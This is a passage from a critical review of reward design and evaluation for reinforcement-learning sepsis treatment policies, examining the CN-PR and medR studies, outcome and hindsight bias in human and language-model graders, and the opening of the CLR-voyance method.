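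Tan and colleagues then correlated each patient's total CN-PR reward with outcomes in the hospital's tables, and did the same for the three comparison rewards. One outcome was organ-support-free days, the number of days in the first week on which a patient was alive and needed no vasopressor, ventilator or dialysis. Another was time to shock resolution, the time from the onset of sepsis until the patient was stable without vasopressors.

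| Reward | Organ-support-free days | Time to shock resolution | Death in hospital | Mean fluid dose | Mean vasopressor dose | Discharge scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CN-PR | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.57 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| SOFA-lactate | 0.30 | −0.03 | −0.63 | −0.06 | −0.08 | 0.40 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.64 | −0.02 | −0.15 | 0.41 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | −0.12 | −0.48 | −0.07 | −0.17 | 0.41 |

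CN-PR has the strongest correlation in every column except death. Tan and colleagues conclude that the reward captures clinically meaningful quality beyond the labels it was trained on. But several of these outcomes were used to construct the labels or the reward itself.

Death is the clearest case because the scale places every survivor above every patient who died. A reward trained to reproduce those scores has to correlate with mortality if training worked at all. The discharge scale has a similar problem. The language model is given the discharge destination in the summary, and the prompt explains how to interpret it, with home counting as a sign of good recovery and hospice as the end of life. The correlation of 0.59 is the highest in the table, but the reward was trained on scores from a model that had been given the discharge destination.

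The reward network's inputs include whether the patient is on a ventilator and how much vasopressor the doctors gave. The outcome counts days without either over a week, and the first days of that week overlap with the network's input record. Rewards that were simply low for ventilated patients on vasopressors would correlate well with organ-support-free days and shock resolution, whether or not they distinguished good doses from bad ones.

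The survival-only row looks odd. A reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death is the same information as the mortality column, so the correlation should be exactly −1, yet it is −0.64. The likely reason is discounting, which gives survivors different returns if their records differ in length. Every survivor still ranks above everyone who died, but Spearman correlation compares this graded order with an outcome that has only two values. If *p* is the share of patients who died and *A* is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher return than a randomly chosen patient who died, then, without ties,

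$$\rho = -(2A - 1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With a death rate of 15.3% and perfect separation (*A* = 1), this gives a correlation of −0.62. Ties between stays of equal length can make it slightly stronger, so −0.64 is about the limit.

By the same formula, CN-PR's −0.57 corresponds to an *A* of about 0.96, meaning that the survivor has the higher total reward in 96 of 100 such pairs. That is surprisingly high for a function of at most 72 hours of readings and doses, since many of the deaths came later. The early readings may be that informative, but something simpler, such as the length of the record, could also indicate the outcome, and this is worth checking. In either case, the reward seems to reflect mainly how likely the patient was to survive, and how ill the patient was on arrival can account for much of that.

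Tan and colleagues ran two controls on the reward, training one version without the relevance weights and another on scores shuffled among the patients. Neither control addresses this circularity. Shuffling breaks the link between a patient and everything in the score, including whether the patient died. If the real scores do better than shuffled ones, they contain some information, but it could be only whether the patient survived. Dropping the relevance weights can show whether they help the reward track outcomes, but the training labels still come from the same scale.

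A more informative control would train the same network with the same loss but without any notes. Researchers could use the tables alone to rank the stays from worst to best outcome: death, discharge to hospice or with new dialysis, discharge to a nursing facility, and discharge home. If a reward trained on that ranking reached similar correlations, the summaries would have added little. If its correlations were much lower, that would be good evidence that a language model can extract useful information from the notes that the tables lack.

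A comparison with NEWS2 offers a partial substitute. CN-PR gives a reward at every step, which could by itself explain an advantage over survival alone. But NEWS2 also gives a reward at every step, and CN-PR does better. Tan and colleagues infer that the quality of the signal matters, not just its frequency, and the comparison supports this. However, NEWS2 was designed to flag deteriorating patients on a ward, whereas the CN-PR network was fitted to the outcomes of the patients in this study through their scores, so its advantage over NEWS2 may come from the fitting.

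The reward also depends on the dose, in a pattern that clinicians would recognise. For patients with a SOFA score under 5, it falls as fluids or vasopressors increase. For patients above 15, moderate treatment gets a higher reward than minimal treatment. The pattern could still be misleading, because a patient with a low SOFA score who gets a vasopressor probably worried the doctors for some reason that the score doesn't capture. The reward may be lower because of that reason and not because of the drug.

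### Distance from the doctors' doses

To test the policies, Tan and colleagues measured how far the doctors' treatment was from what each policy would have recommended. Dose levels are numbered from 0 to 4. If the policy recommends fluid level 2 and no vasopressor (level 0), and the doctors gave fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2, the distance for that step is √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. They averaged the distance over each patient's record and regressed each outcome on the average, adjusting for age, other illnesses, and baseline SOFA, lactate, shock index and ventilation. A policy does well on this test if patients had better outcomes when their doctors' treatment happened to be closer to what it would have recommended.

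The coefficients below are for a one-standard-deviation increase in distance. The coefficients for death are in log-odds, and the dose rows are averages per four-hour step.

| Outcome | CN-PR | SOFA-lactate | Survival only | NEWS2 | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| Organ-support-free days | −0.84 | −0.64 | −0.62 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hours to shock resolution | 7.79 | 5.35 | 5.12 | 6.46 | −4.17 |
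| Discharge scale (0 to 7) | −0.47 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| Mean fluid dose (mL) | 60.7 | 16.8 | 17.8 | 32.0 | 14.5 |
| Mean vasopressor dose (mcg) | 4.86 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 1.83 | 0.90 |

Patients whose treatment was one standard deviation further from the CN-PR policy had about 62% higher odds of dying, 0.84 fewer days free of organ support and nearly eight more hours of shock. For death, CN-PR's coefficient is similar to those of the SOFA-lactate and survival policies. The paper's main result is that CN-PR has the largest coefficient for every other outcome.

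Such tests suffer from *confounding by severity*, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, who do worse whatever treatment they get. If a policy always recommended no fluid and no vasopressor, the distance from it would be the dose that the doctors gave. Patients far from this policy would die more often, stay in shock longer and need more organ support, so the policy would look excellent.

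CN-PR's policy isn't that extreme, but it does recommend minimal treatment for less severe cases. In the last two rows of the table, patients far from the CN-PR policy received much more of both treatments, and the coefficient for fluids was more than three times the survival policy's. Tan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the policy achieves favourable outcomes with less intervention. A simpler reading is that a policy that recommends low doses will be far from patients who received high ones. Those patients then do worse on two of the outcomes almost by definition, since a patient on vasopressors is losing vasopressor-free days and hasn't yet met the definition of shock resolution.

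Adjusting for severity at baseline helps, but a patient's condition changes over 72 hours. Two patients may arrive with the same SOFA score and lactate, and one may collapse on the second day, so her doctors start norepinephrine. If the policy recommends a lower dose than they gave, the distance between her treatment and the policy's recommendation increases. The regression can't separate the effect of the dose from the effect of the collapse, because it includes no measurements taken after baseline. Tan and colleagues state that their analyses show associations, not causal effects, and that confounding may remain.

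The CN-PR paper includes a random policy, which picks each of the 25 actions equally often, to check that the associations don't come from variation in treatment itself. The paper describes the random policy's results as weak or inconsistent. Its coefficient for death is close to zero, but its coefficients for organ-support-free days (0.21) and shock resolution (−4.17 hours) both have p below 0.001. A policy that ignores the patient should have no connection with how long shock lasts, yet 4.17 hours is more than half the size of CN-PR's coefficient.

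The explanation is again the dose. A dose drawn at random from levels 0 to 4 is on average 2.0 levels away from either end of the scale, but only 1.2 levels away from the middle. Patients who received nothing are therefore further from the random policy than patients on the middle dose, and they also tend to be healthier. That would explain why the random policy's coefficients for recovery have the opposite sign to the other policies' in the table. Patients on the top dose are just as far from the random policy as those who received nothing, which may be why greater distance from it also goes with slightly higher average doses.

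*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described this problem years before CN-PR. It examined plots of mortality against the difference between the dose a policy recommended and the dose doctors gave. These plots typically form a U, with the lowest mortality where doctors and policy agree, and researchers had presented them as support for learned policies. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that treated at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors the three curves were indistinguishable, partly because the lower dose levels were tiny compared with the highest one, so most recommendations were close to zero on the plot. They advised researchers to avoid such measures.

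CN-PR's version of the test is better than the plots. It measures distance in dose levels instead of amounts, adjusts for baseline severity and compares several learned policies, and its random policy does not reproduce the results of the learned ones. But it leaves out a policy of no treatment, the comparison that Gottesman and colleagues found so revealing. That comparison matters more here than the random one because CN-PR's policy often recommends low doses. If distance from no treatment predicted shock resolution as strongly as distance from CN-PR's policy does, the test would provide almost no evidence about the reward.

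Palliative care can create a different distortion. When doctors stop escalating treatment for a dying patient, low doses precede death, and an algorithm may misinterpret this pattern or copy it. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a failure caused by this confounder and reports that a standard error measure does not detect it. The paper calls evaluation methodology the core barrier to using such systems in intensive care.

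The CN-PR policy's recommendations are somewhat reassuring. Earlier policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Gottesman and colleagues traced this to the data. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly tried. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) cites a similar critique from 2019. CN-PR's policy instead shifts towards moderate fluids and selective use of vasopressors for patients with a SOFA score of 8 or more. Urine output and SOFA are among the readings that best predict both the policy's choices and the doctors', which makes the policy plausible but doesn't show that its doses are better.

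### Estimating survival under the policy

Off-policy evaluation would address the question more directly, but Tan and colleagues decided against it. They argue that such methods usually estimate a policy's value under a given reward, so comparing the values of their four policies, each trained on a different reward, would be ill-posed. Evaluating all four under CN-PR's own reward would favour CN-PR.

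The objection holds for the training rewards, but researchers can evaluate every policy on the same outcome. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) estimates hospital survival under several sepsis policies, including a random one and one that imitates the doctors. It uses the same 500 test patients for each policy and two estimators that tend to fail in different ways. One predicts the outcome with a fitted model, and the other corrects such predictions with weighted records. Tan and colleagues could have estimated survival for their policies in the same way.

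The answer might not have been trustworthy. Pei and colleagues set survival at +1 and death at −1, and their best-known result is a gain of 0.214 over the doctors, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The test patients' records averaged just under ten steps, and 15.2% of the patients died. If the gain came from survival alone, it would mean preventing about 12 of the 15 deaths per 100 patients. Even the bottom of the interval would mean preventing about five. It is hard to believe that adjusting two treatments could prevent most sepsis deaths in an intensive care unit.

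Gottesman and colleagues show why the estimates are so fragile. When a policy recommends exactly one action for each state, the methods that reweight past records can use a patient's record only if the doctors took the recommended action at every step. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients were also unusual, since their stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 in the whole cohort. Even under a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

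One of the estimators ranked a policy of never treating anyone above every other policy. The only records that matched this policy came from patients who had needed no fluids or vasopressors, and such patients usually survive. A model-based estimate had less random variation but was far too optimistic. The value it gave the learned policy would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Gottesman and colleagues recommend always reporting how many patients an estimate effectively uses, and keeping to policies close enough to doctors' practice that the records can be used to evaluate them.

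Some studies report a policy's agreement with clinicians as a result in its own right. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures it alongside policy quality and safety because the policy can't be tested on live patients. High agreement makes a policy easier to evaluate and probably safer, but a policy that copied clinicians perfectly would score 100% without improving treatment. Luo therefore urges researchers to compare learned policies with imitation and with simple rules, but the CN-PR comparisons include neither.

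Tan and colleagues call for simulation studies and for silent deployment, in which a system makes recommendations during real care without doctors acting on them. Silent deployment would show whether the system works on live data and whether its advice looks safe to clinicians, but not whether patients do better when its advice is followed, because doctors would still choose the doses.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

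Even if a better evaluation found the CN-PR policy to be good, that wouldn't prove that its reward was right. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards, which were either all zero, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. In a simulated task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling, the resulting policies often did much better than the policy that had produced the data, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true reward. The paper reports similar results across dozens of datasets and several algorithms, including the conservative Q-learning that CN-PR uses.

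The effect depends partly on *pessimism*, a general term for penalizing poorly documented actions, as conservative Q-learning does. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a pessimistic policy stays where data are plentiful, even if there are better actions elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm will avoid actions that lead outside the data, whether immediately or later. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct, but the term does not refer to patients' survival.

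The result also depends on favourable data. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid has to reach a key and avoid lava. The recordings that touched lava stopped early, and those that reached the key ran longest. An algorithm that prefers to stay within the data for as long as possible therefore reaches the key under any of the spoiled rewards, while an agent that only copies the recordings fails. Li and colleagues say healthcare data can also be favourable, because qualified people make the decisions and step in to prevent disasters. A pessimistic sepsis policy will avoid most absurd doses because doctors avoided them.

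Long recordings were the good ones in the grid data, but among the sepsis patients in the CN-PR cohort, those who died had spent longer in intensive care than the survivors. Li and colleagues warn that even the correct reward may lead to the wrong behaviour when the bias in the data conflicts with the user's aim. It is therefore uncertain how far their result applies to sepsis.

They also found that with more varied data, an algorithm can learn a better policy, but the policy depends more on getting the reward right. A later paper on industrial scheduling, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), is consistent with this. Algorithms learned well from random schedules, which contain many more alternatives than the output of a good scheduling rule, but the advantage of random schedules shrank or reversed when the reward no longer matched the objective. Records of doctors' sepsis treatment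 have narrower coverage, since most of the recorded actions are low doses. A policy learned from such data may look sensible under many different rewards.

Tan and colleagues stress that all four learned policies in the CN-PR study share the same data, algorithm and settings. The survival instinct therefore can't easily explain why their coefficients differ, and the differences presumably come from the rewards. But it does make the policy's good behaviour weaker evidence that the scores are good. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, to measure how much of a policy's performance comes from the data and the pessimism regardless of the rewards. Tan and colleagues could have done this, because they had already trained a reward on shuffled scores. They trained no policy on it, so nobody knows whether that policy would also have recommended minimal treatment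 for mild cases and moderate fluids for severe ones.

### The Amsterdam patients

For external validation, Tan and colleagues used about 4,400 patients with sepsis from an Amsterdam University Medical Center database covering 2003 to 2016. The database lacked some of the Boston variables, including two clotting tests and the index of other illnesses, so the researchers trained a second reward on the Boston data using only the variables that both hospitals record. They applied this reward to the Amsterdam patients without adjustment, then trained new policies on the Amsterdam data.

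The transferred reward did well in Amsterdam. Its correlation was 0.74 with organ-support-free days, compared with 0.48 in Boston, and −0.36 with time to shock resolution. It still correlated more strongly with both outcomes than the other rewards did, but their correlations rose too. The correlation between survival alone and organ-support-free days rose from 0.38 to 0.68, so CN-PR's advantage shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. Mortality was higher in Amsterdam, at 22%, and organ-support-free days seem to depend more on which patients died there.

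With 22% deaths, the strongest correlation with mortality that a reward without ties could have is −0.72. CN-PR's was −0.69, so in about 98 of 100 pairs of one survivor and one patient who died, the survivor had the higher reward. That would mean a function trained in another country and limited to the first days of illness did better here than in the country where it was trained. Either the readings are extraordinarily predictive or something in the way the records end reveals the outcome. The second possibility needs to be ruled out before the correlation is treated as evidence of quality.

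The policy results were similar to those from Boston but weaker. Each additional standard deviation of distance from the CN-PR policy was associated with 0.59 fewer organ-support-free days and 5.6 more hours of shock. These were still the largest coefficients of any policy, although their 95% intervals overlap with those of the survival policy. Tan and colleagues say that the relative order of the policies stayed consistent. CN-PR did stay first on these two outcomes, but NEWS2 fell from second place to last among the learned policies on shock resolution. The random policy again had a highly significant coefficient for shock, at −3.27 hours, so the link between distance and dose seems to hold in the Amsterdam data too.

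These results suggest that the relation the network learned between readings, doses and outcomes is not specific to one Boston hospital. They do not test the language model's scores, because nobody scored any Amsterdam notes. The Amsterdam database also did not record where patients went after discharge, so the comparison could not include the outcome with which CN-PR had its highest correlation in Boston. To find out whether the labels are reliable at other hospitals, researchers would have to run the prompt on summaries from another hospital, where doctors may write down different things, and check the scores against charts from the same stays.

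## Scoring each treatment step: the medR experiments

CN-PR's language model gives each hospital stay one score, and a separate network estimates which doses contributed to it. A more direct approach is to have the language model assign credit to each treatment step. Xu and colleagues tried this in their February 2026 experiments on medR, a system for designing rewards, and concluded that language models are "ill-suited" to the task. Mengling Feng is the senior author on both the medR and CN-PR papers.

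In the medR experiments, the model was given tables of measurements and doses, not clinical notes. The results still matter for scores based on notes, because a model that scores earlier decisions from a discharge summary is also given the outcome of the stay.

### Dividing 15 points among the steps

Xu and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of CN-PR's scorer, each patient's whole trajectory in one-hour steps, along with whether the patient had survived. The model had 15 points to distribute for a survivor and −15 for a patient who died. It assigned them to the steps it rated as decisive and gave the rest zero. The researchers then made sure the rewards for each stay totaled exactly 15 or −15.

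Suppose a patient died after 30 hours. The model might give −9 to the sixth hour, when the doctors withheld a vasopressor despite very low blood pressure, and −6 to the twentieth, when they gave a lot of fluid even though the patient's lungs were failing. The learning algorithm then has two specific decisions to learn from instead of a single penalty at the end. The model assigns credit using its medical knowledge, whereas CN-PR's network has to infer which doses mattered by comparing thousands of patients.

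A drawback of the fixed total is that it penalizes treatment by 15 points whenever a patient dies and rewards it by 15 points whenever a patient survives, regardless of how good the treatment was.

### A reward function written by a language model

Xu and colleagues prefer to have a language model write the reward function as code, which they can check before using it. They first give the model statistics on each variable, such as how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death, and ask it to pick the seven most useful. They repeat this, keep the variables it picks at least 60% of the time, and ask clinicians to review them. For sepsis, the final list has six variables: SOFA, base excess (a measure of acid build-up), lactate, urine output, mean blood pressure and heart rate.

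The model then writes 20 candidate functions. Each is built on a *potential*, Φ, which measures how healthy the patient's readings look. The reward for a step is the change in potential minus a cost for the doses:

$$r = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t+1) - \Phi(s, t) - \lambda\, C(a)$$

In a sample sepsis function from the paper, a mean blood pressure of 75 mmHg gets the full score and one of 58 gets 0.64. Older readings count for less, so one taken six hours ago has 37% of the weight of a new one. The whole potential also halves every 48 hours to encourage early stabilisation.

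Summing these rewards over a stay cancels the intermediate potentials. The total is the discounted final potential minus the initial potential, minus the penalties for doses. A policy therefore can't accumulate reward by keeping a patient in a fair but unchanging condition, a form of reward hacking that Xu and colleagues attribute to some hand-built rewards.

But the sample function has its own problems. Its potential always lies between 0 and 1, so even a complete recovery can earn at most 1 point over the whole stay. Middle doses of fluid and vasopressor together subtract 0.25 points an hour, so four hours of them cancel out that point. Xu and colleagues report as a strength that their policies give lower doses than policies trained on hand-built rewards. Penalties this large would likely lead to low doses whether or not they are good for patients.

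The function also has no term for death, so a patient who dies can have a higher return than one who recovers. Suppose two patients start in the same condition and receive neither drug. One dies after six hours with readings worth 0.3, and the other recovers to 0.9 by hour 72. After the time decay and a discount factor of 0.99, those final readings are worth 0.26 and 0.15, respectively.

Xu and colleagues' checks should weed out functions that often make this mistake. The researchers test whether a candidate's total reward for each stay correlates with survival and a stable SOFA score, with fresh readings, and with improvement at low doses. They then choose a candidate that balances the three. For sepsis, medR's reward reached a correlation of 0.68 on the survival check, so such reversals are probably uncommon in real records. Clinicians can also read the code and object to a particular threshold.

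### Results for sepsis, ventilation and dialysis

The experiments covered 7,501 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, 2,168 on ventilators from a database of many US hospitals, and 857 on continuous dialysis in Amsterdam. The ventilation policy chose among 18 combinations of pressure, oxygen and breath volume, and the dialysis policy set a flow rate.

The table shows how often each policy chose the same action as the doctors of patients who survived, and each policy's estimated value. Xu and colleagues estimated the values by reweighting past records, a form of off-policy evaluation. Higher values (closer to zero) are better.

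| Source of the reward | Agreement: sepsis (%) | Agreement: ventilation (%) | Agreement: dialysis dose (%) | Value: sepsis | Value: ventilation | Value: dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own treatment | – | – | – | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only (±100) | 25.4 | 19.8 | 50.8 | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Hand-built, physiology | 27.5 | 21.2 | 54.6 | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
| Hand-built, physiology and survival | 27.5 | 21.3 | 56.5 | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
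| Direct scoring by GPT-OSS-20B | 24.8 | 21.9 | 50.6 | −17.9 | −20.7 | −39.0 |
| Code in one attempt, GPT-5 | 27.6 | 21.1 | 54.2 | −28.7 | −22.0 | −39.9 |
| Code in one attempt, Qwen3-Max | 27.6 | 21.3 | 53.8 | −15.2 | −24.1 | −41.2 |
| medR with GPT-OSS-20B | 27.5 | 24.1 | 53.8 | −12.4 | −18.4 | −39.5 |
| medR with GPT-4 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 66.4 | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues' main evidence against direct scoring is the dialysis dose, where it reached 50.6% agreement and medR reached 66.4%. But GPT-4 wrote the code for the 66.4% result. When medR used GPT-OSS-20B, the same model as the direct scorer, agreement was 53.8%. That three-point gap means little because the standard deviation between training runs was about 15 points for direct scoring and 12 for medR. The 53.8% may also be a misprint, because the paper reports identical dialysis figures, including the standard deviations,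 for code that Qwen3-Max wrote in one attempt. In a second table, which is not limited to survivors, medR with GPT-OSS-20B reached a similar 54.4%.

Agreement with survivors' doctors is also an odd test for Xu and colleagues to choose. They argue against using survival as a reward because robust patients can survive poor decisions, but that is also a reason not to treat survivors' doctors as a model.

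On estimated value, direct scoring did better than "ill-suited" suggests. For ventilation, it scored −20.7, while the best hand-built reward scored −24.3, and their 95% intervals do not overlap. It also beat both functions written in one attempt. It scored below medR with the same model, but those intervals overlap. For dialysis, direct scoring was half a point ahead of medR with the same model, but the intervals are too wide to tell any of the learned policies apart. Direct scoring was clearly worse than medR only for sepsis, where medR was barely ahead of a hand-built reward based on SOFA.

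The comparison with the survival-only reward tests credit assignment most directly. Both rewards give every survivor the same total and every patient who died the negative of that total, so they differ mainly in how many points each treatment step receives. Letting the model distribute the points raised the estimated value from −45.3 to −17.9 for sepsis and from −31.1 to −20.7 for ventilation, with no clear difference for dialysis. These results are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' statement that the model "fails to perform temporal credit assignment".

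They also report that direct scoring does badly on two of medR's three checks, those for fresh readings and for low doses. But as the formulas are written, all three checks use only the total reward for each stay, which under direct scoring is 15 or −15 however the model divides the points. The checks therefore cannot measure how well the model picked its decisive steps, because random picks would give the same result.

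The experiments also tested only one model as a direct scorer, and it was small. Xu and colleagues used GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max for the code written in one attempt because it needed few model calls. The medR results don't show whether a stronger direct scorer would have done better or worse.

### A yardstick from another language model

Xu and colleagues estimated every policy's value using rewards from another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which had not produced any of the training rewards. This kept the comparison from favouring any one method's own reward. But the experiment therefore relied on a language model's labels to conclude that language models make poor reward functions.

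The paper doesn't specify whether DeepSeek-R1 scored the steps directly or wrote a function to score them. If it scored them directly, its labels may share tendencies with GPT-OSS-20B's, such as singling out dramatic moments, which would favour the direct scorer. If it wrote a function based on physiology, the labels would favour medR and the hand-built physiological rewards. The SOFA reward's strong results for sepsis are consistent with the second possibility but don't establish it.

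These values also can't be converted into lives saved. Xu and colleagues report that medR improved on clinicians by 77.3% for sepsis, which is the increase from −54.5 to −12.4 divided by 54.5. By the same calculation, the supposedly unsuitable direct scorer improved on them by 67%. Both percentages depend on where zero falls on DeepSeek-R1's scale, so adding a constant to every policy's value would change the percentages without changing the policies.

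The reweighting adds uncertainty because the sepsis policies matched doctors on only about a quarter of hourly steps. Xu and colleagues report confidence intervals but not the effective number of patients behind each estimate.

### Judging decisions by how they turned out

Xu and colleagues attribute the direct scorer's failures to hindsight. They say a model that knows the outcome tends to invent good or bad marks throughout the trajectory. This is plausible, but they did not test a version that hid the outcome. Their fixed total also required the model to grade each stay by its outcome, so we can't tell from this experiment how much hindsight the model would have added on its own.

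Psychologists distinguish two related errors. *Outcome bias* is judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. *Hindsight bias* is overestimating how predictable a result was once you know it. A reviewer who learns that a patient died may think that the doctors chose badly, that they should have seen the death coming, or both.

Outcomes are still useful evidence in large numbers. If 80 of 100 similar patients survive after one dose and only 60 of 100 do after another, the first dose may well be better, because good and bad luck in individual cases largely cancels out. Ordinary reinforcement learning from survival depends on this averaging.

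The scores become misleading when the patient's outcome affects which decision gets the credit. Suppose 100 similar patients all receive fluids in the first hour and a vasopressor in the third, and 80 survive. A model might score the fluids +15 whenever the patient lives and the vasopressor −15 whenever the patient dies. Across all 100 patients, the fluids then average +12 and the vasopressor −3, although every patient received both. Adding more patients would not correct this, and the policy could learn to avoid a vasopressor that did no harm.

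People make such errors even when they know better. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to evaluate medical decisions and gambles, and gave them all the information the decision-maker had. Participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Participants who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but they had let outcomes affect them anyway.

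Knowing the outcome can also bias doctors' judgments of care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The anaesthesiologists tended to rate the same care as less appropriate when the injury was permanent.

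More recent experiments have found the same pattern. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners graded diagnostic decisions in cases where only the last sentence varied. They gave an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 was a failing grade. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* tested 191 clinicians, most of them emergency physicians, on four cases. A bad outcome lowered their ratings of the care in three of the cases. The exception was a case designed to show excellent care, which suggests that outcomes have more influence where the right decision is debatable, as it is for fluid and vasopressor doses in sepsis.

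Language models can show a much larger effect. In a test of GPT-4 reported in PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, the model rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85% of its answers when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. GPT-4 is an old model, but newer work suggests a similar problem. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) showed clinical AI systems a complete patient record, including later findings, and asked what they would decide at a given point in the case. It identifies relying prematurely on later findings as a distinct type of failure, and notes that counting only explicit references to those findings underestimates the problem.

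The best-controlled recent test, *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), is not clinical. In it, 11 models wrote lessons from an earlier run of a task in which an agent had chosen between two tools. Sometimes the agent had picked the more reliable tool and it had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then read the lesson and both tools' full track records, and chose a tool for the next run. After such a failure, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note. Most of the effect came from cases where nothing in the record indicated that failures were independent, so a failure could reasonably have looked like a warning. Clinical records rarely show whether a bad result was due to chance.

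Chance outcomes clearly influenced the next decision in six of the 11 models. The effect was small or absent in the other five, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Stronger models may be less prone to this error, though choosing between two tools with known success rates is much easier than judging a vasopressor dose.

### What hiding the outcome would change

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore the ending. Nakayashiki added three sentences to the writing prompt, telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known beforehand. The rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%, so most of the problem remained.

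It is safer not to show the grader how the case ended. PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives this advice to human reviewers who classify diagnostic errors. Researchers could easily do this with structured records like those in the medR experiments by showing the model the record up to each decision, followed by the dose, and asking whether the dose was reasonable. Two patients with the same history and dose would then get the same grade, whether they lived or died.

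This would be expensive, since 7,501 sepsis patients with up to 72 hourly steps each could require as many as 540,000 judgments instead of 7,501. It would also discard the only evidence in the records of whether a treatment worked. The policy would learn to give whatever treatments the language model rates highly, and if the model rated excessive fluid highly, the deaths in the data could not correct the error. medR's functions are a compromise. They score each step using only the patient's readings an hour later, and survival is used to select a function but not to train the policy.

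Hiding the outcome would be far more disruptive for a method that reads discharge summaries. CN-PR's scale consists largely of outcomes. Without them, the scorer would need a new scale for the quality of decisions, but a summary of the whole stay rarely describes each decision as it looked to the doctors at the time.

Deleting the discharge condition and any mention of death would not be enough either, because the writer's knowledge of the patient's outcome shapes the rest of the text. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured a similar problem with diagnoses in MIMIC-IV. Four language models picked the right diagnosis from 50 categories in 25.4% of cases when they read information recorded around the time of arrival, and in 45.3% when they read the history section of the discharge summary. Removing the names of diagnoses from both texts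 lowered accuracy slightly but left the gap at about 20 points. Some of that gap may reflect things the patient did say on arrival, which can't be checked because MIMIC-IV has no emergency doctor's note. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper bound on hindsight. They did not test whether models could also guess survival, but a summary that describes family meetings and a change in the goals of care makes the outcome fairly obvious.

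Notes written during the stay would help, provided that researchers check when each was written, but even these can reveal the outcome early. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a paper on the tone of intensive care notes, warns that mentions of comfort care or bereavement support follow from a decision already made, so they do not predict a death. It recommends repeating analyses without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission, but acknowledges that for patients who die, those hours may also contain some of the most informative notes. Researchers can instead split the record at each decision, giving the policy only the earlier part and allowing the grader to use the later part.

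## Rubrics written from the patient's later record: CLR-voyance

*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to answer clinical questions about inpatients. It splits each hospital record into an earlier and a later part. A second model, the judge, uses the later part to write a question and a rubric for grading the answer.

CN-PR compares different patients, so it can score a mild illness as if it were good treatment. CLR-voyance avoids this by comparing several answers to the same question about the same patient. Training improves the model's advice only if the rubric gives more points to better advice.

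### The past and the future

Nagar and colleagues take hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV and put each one's events in chronological order, including triage readings, laboratory results, prescriptions, transfers and notes. They then cut the sequence at a random point, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the middle event with a standard deviation of one sixth of the sequence, so about two-thirds of the cuts fall in the middle third. The model gets the raw entries before the cut, up to about 65,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with diagnosis codes removed so that it has to work out the diagnosis. The discharge summary normally falls after the cut, where only the judge can read it.

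The paper describes an admission as a partially observable Markov decision process, a series of decisions made without full knowledge of the situation. In training, however, the model makes only one decision per case, which is its answer to a question, and that answer doesn't affect what happens to the patient.

Researchers had already written rubrics for individual medical cases. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) generates them by retrieving similar cases and includes negative criteria for unsafe advice. CLR-voyance is new in writing its rubrics from the patient's own later record.

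### From question to rubric

The judge is Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the first stage, it reads both parts of the record and writes a question, a reference answer with reasoning, and a list of later events that support the answer. The questions cover diagnosis, treatment, procedures and decisions under uncertainty. Each question must be answerable from the earlier part alone, and at least one later event must support the reference answer.

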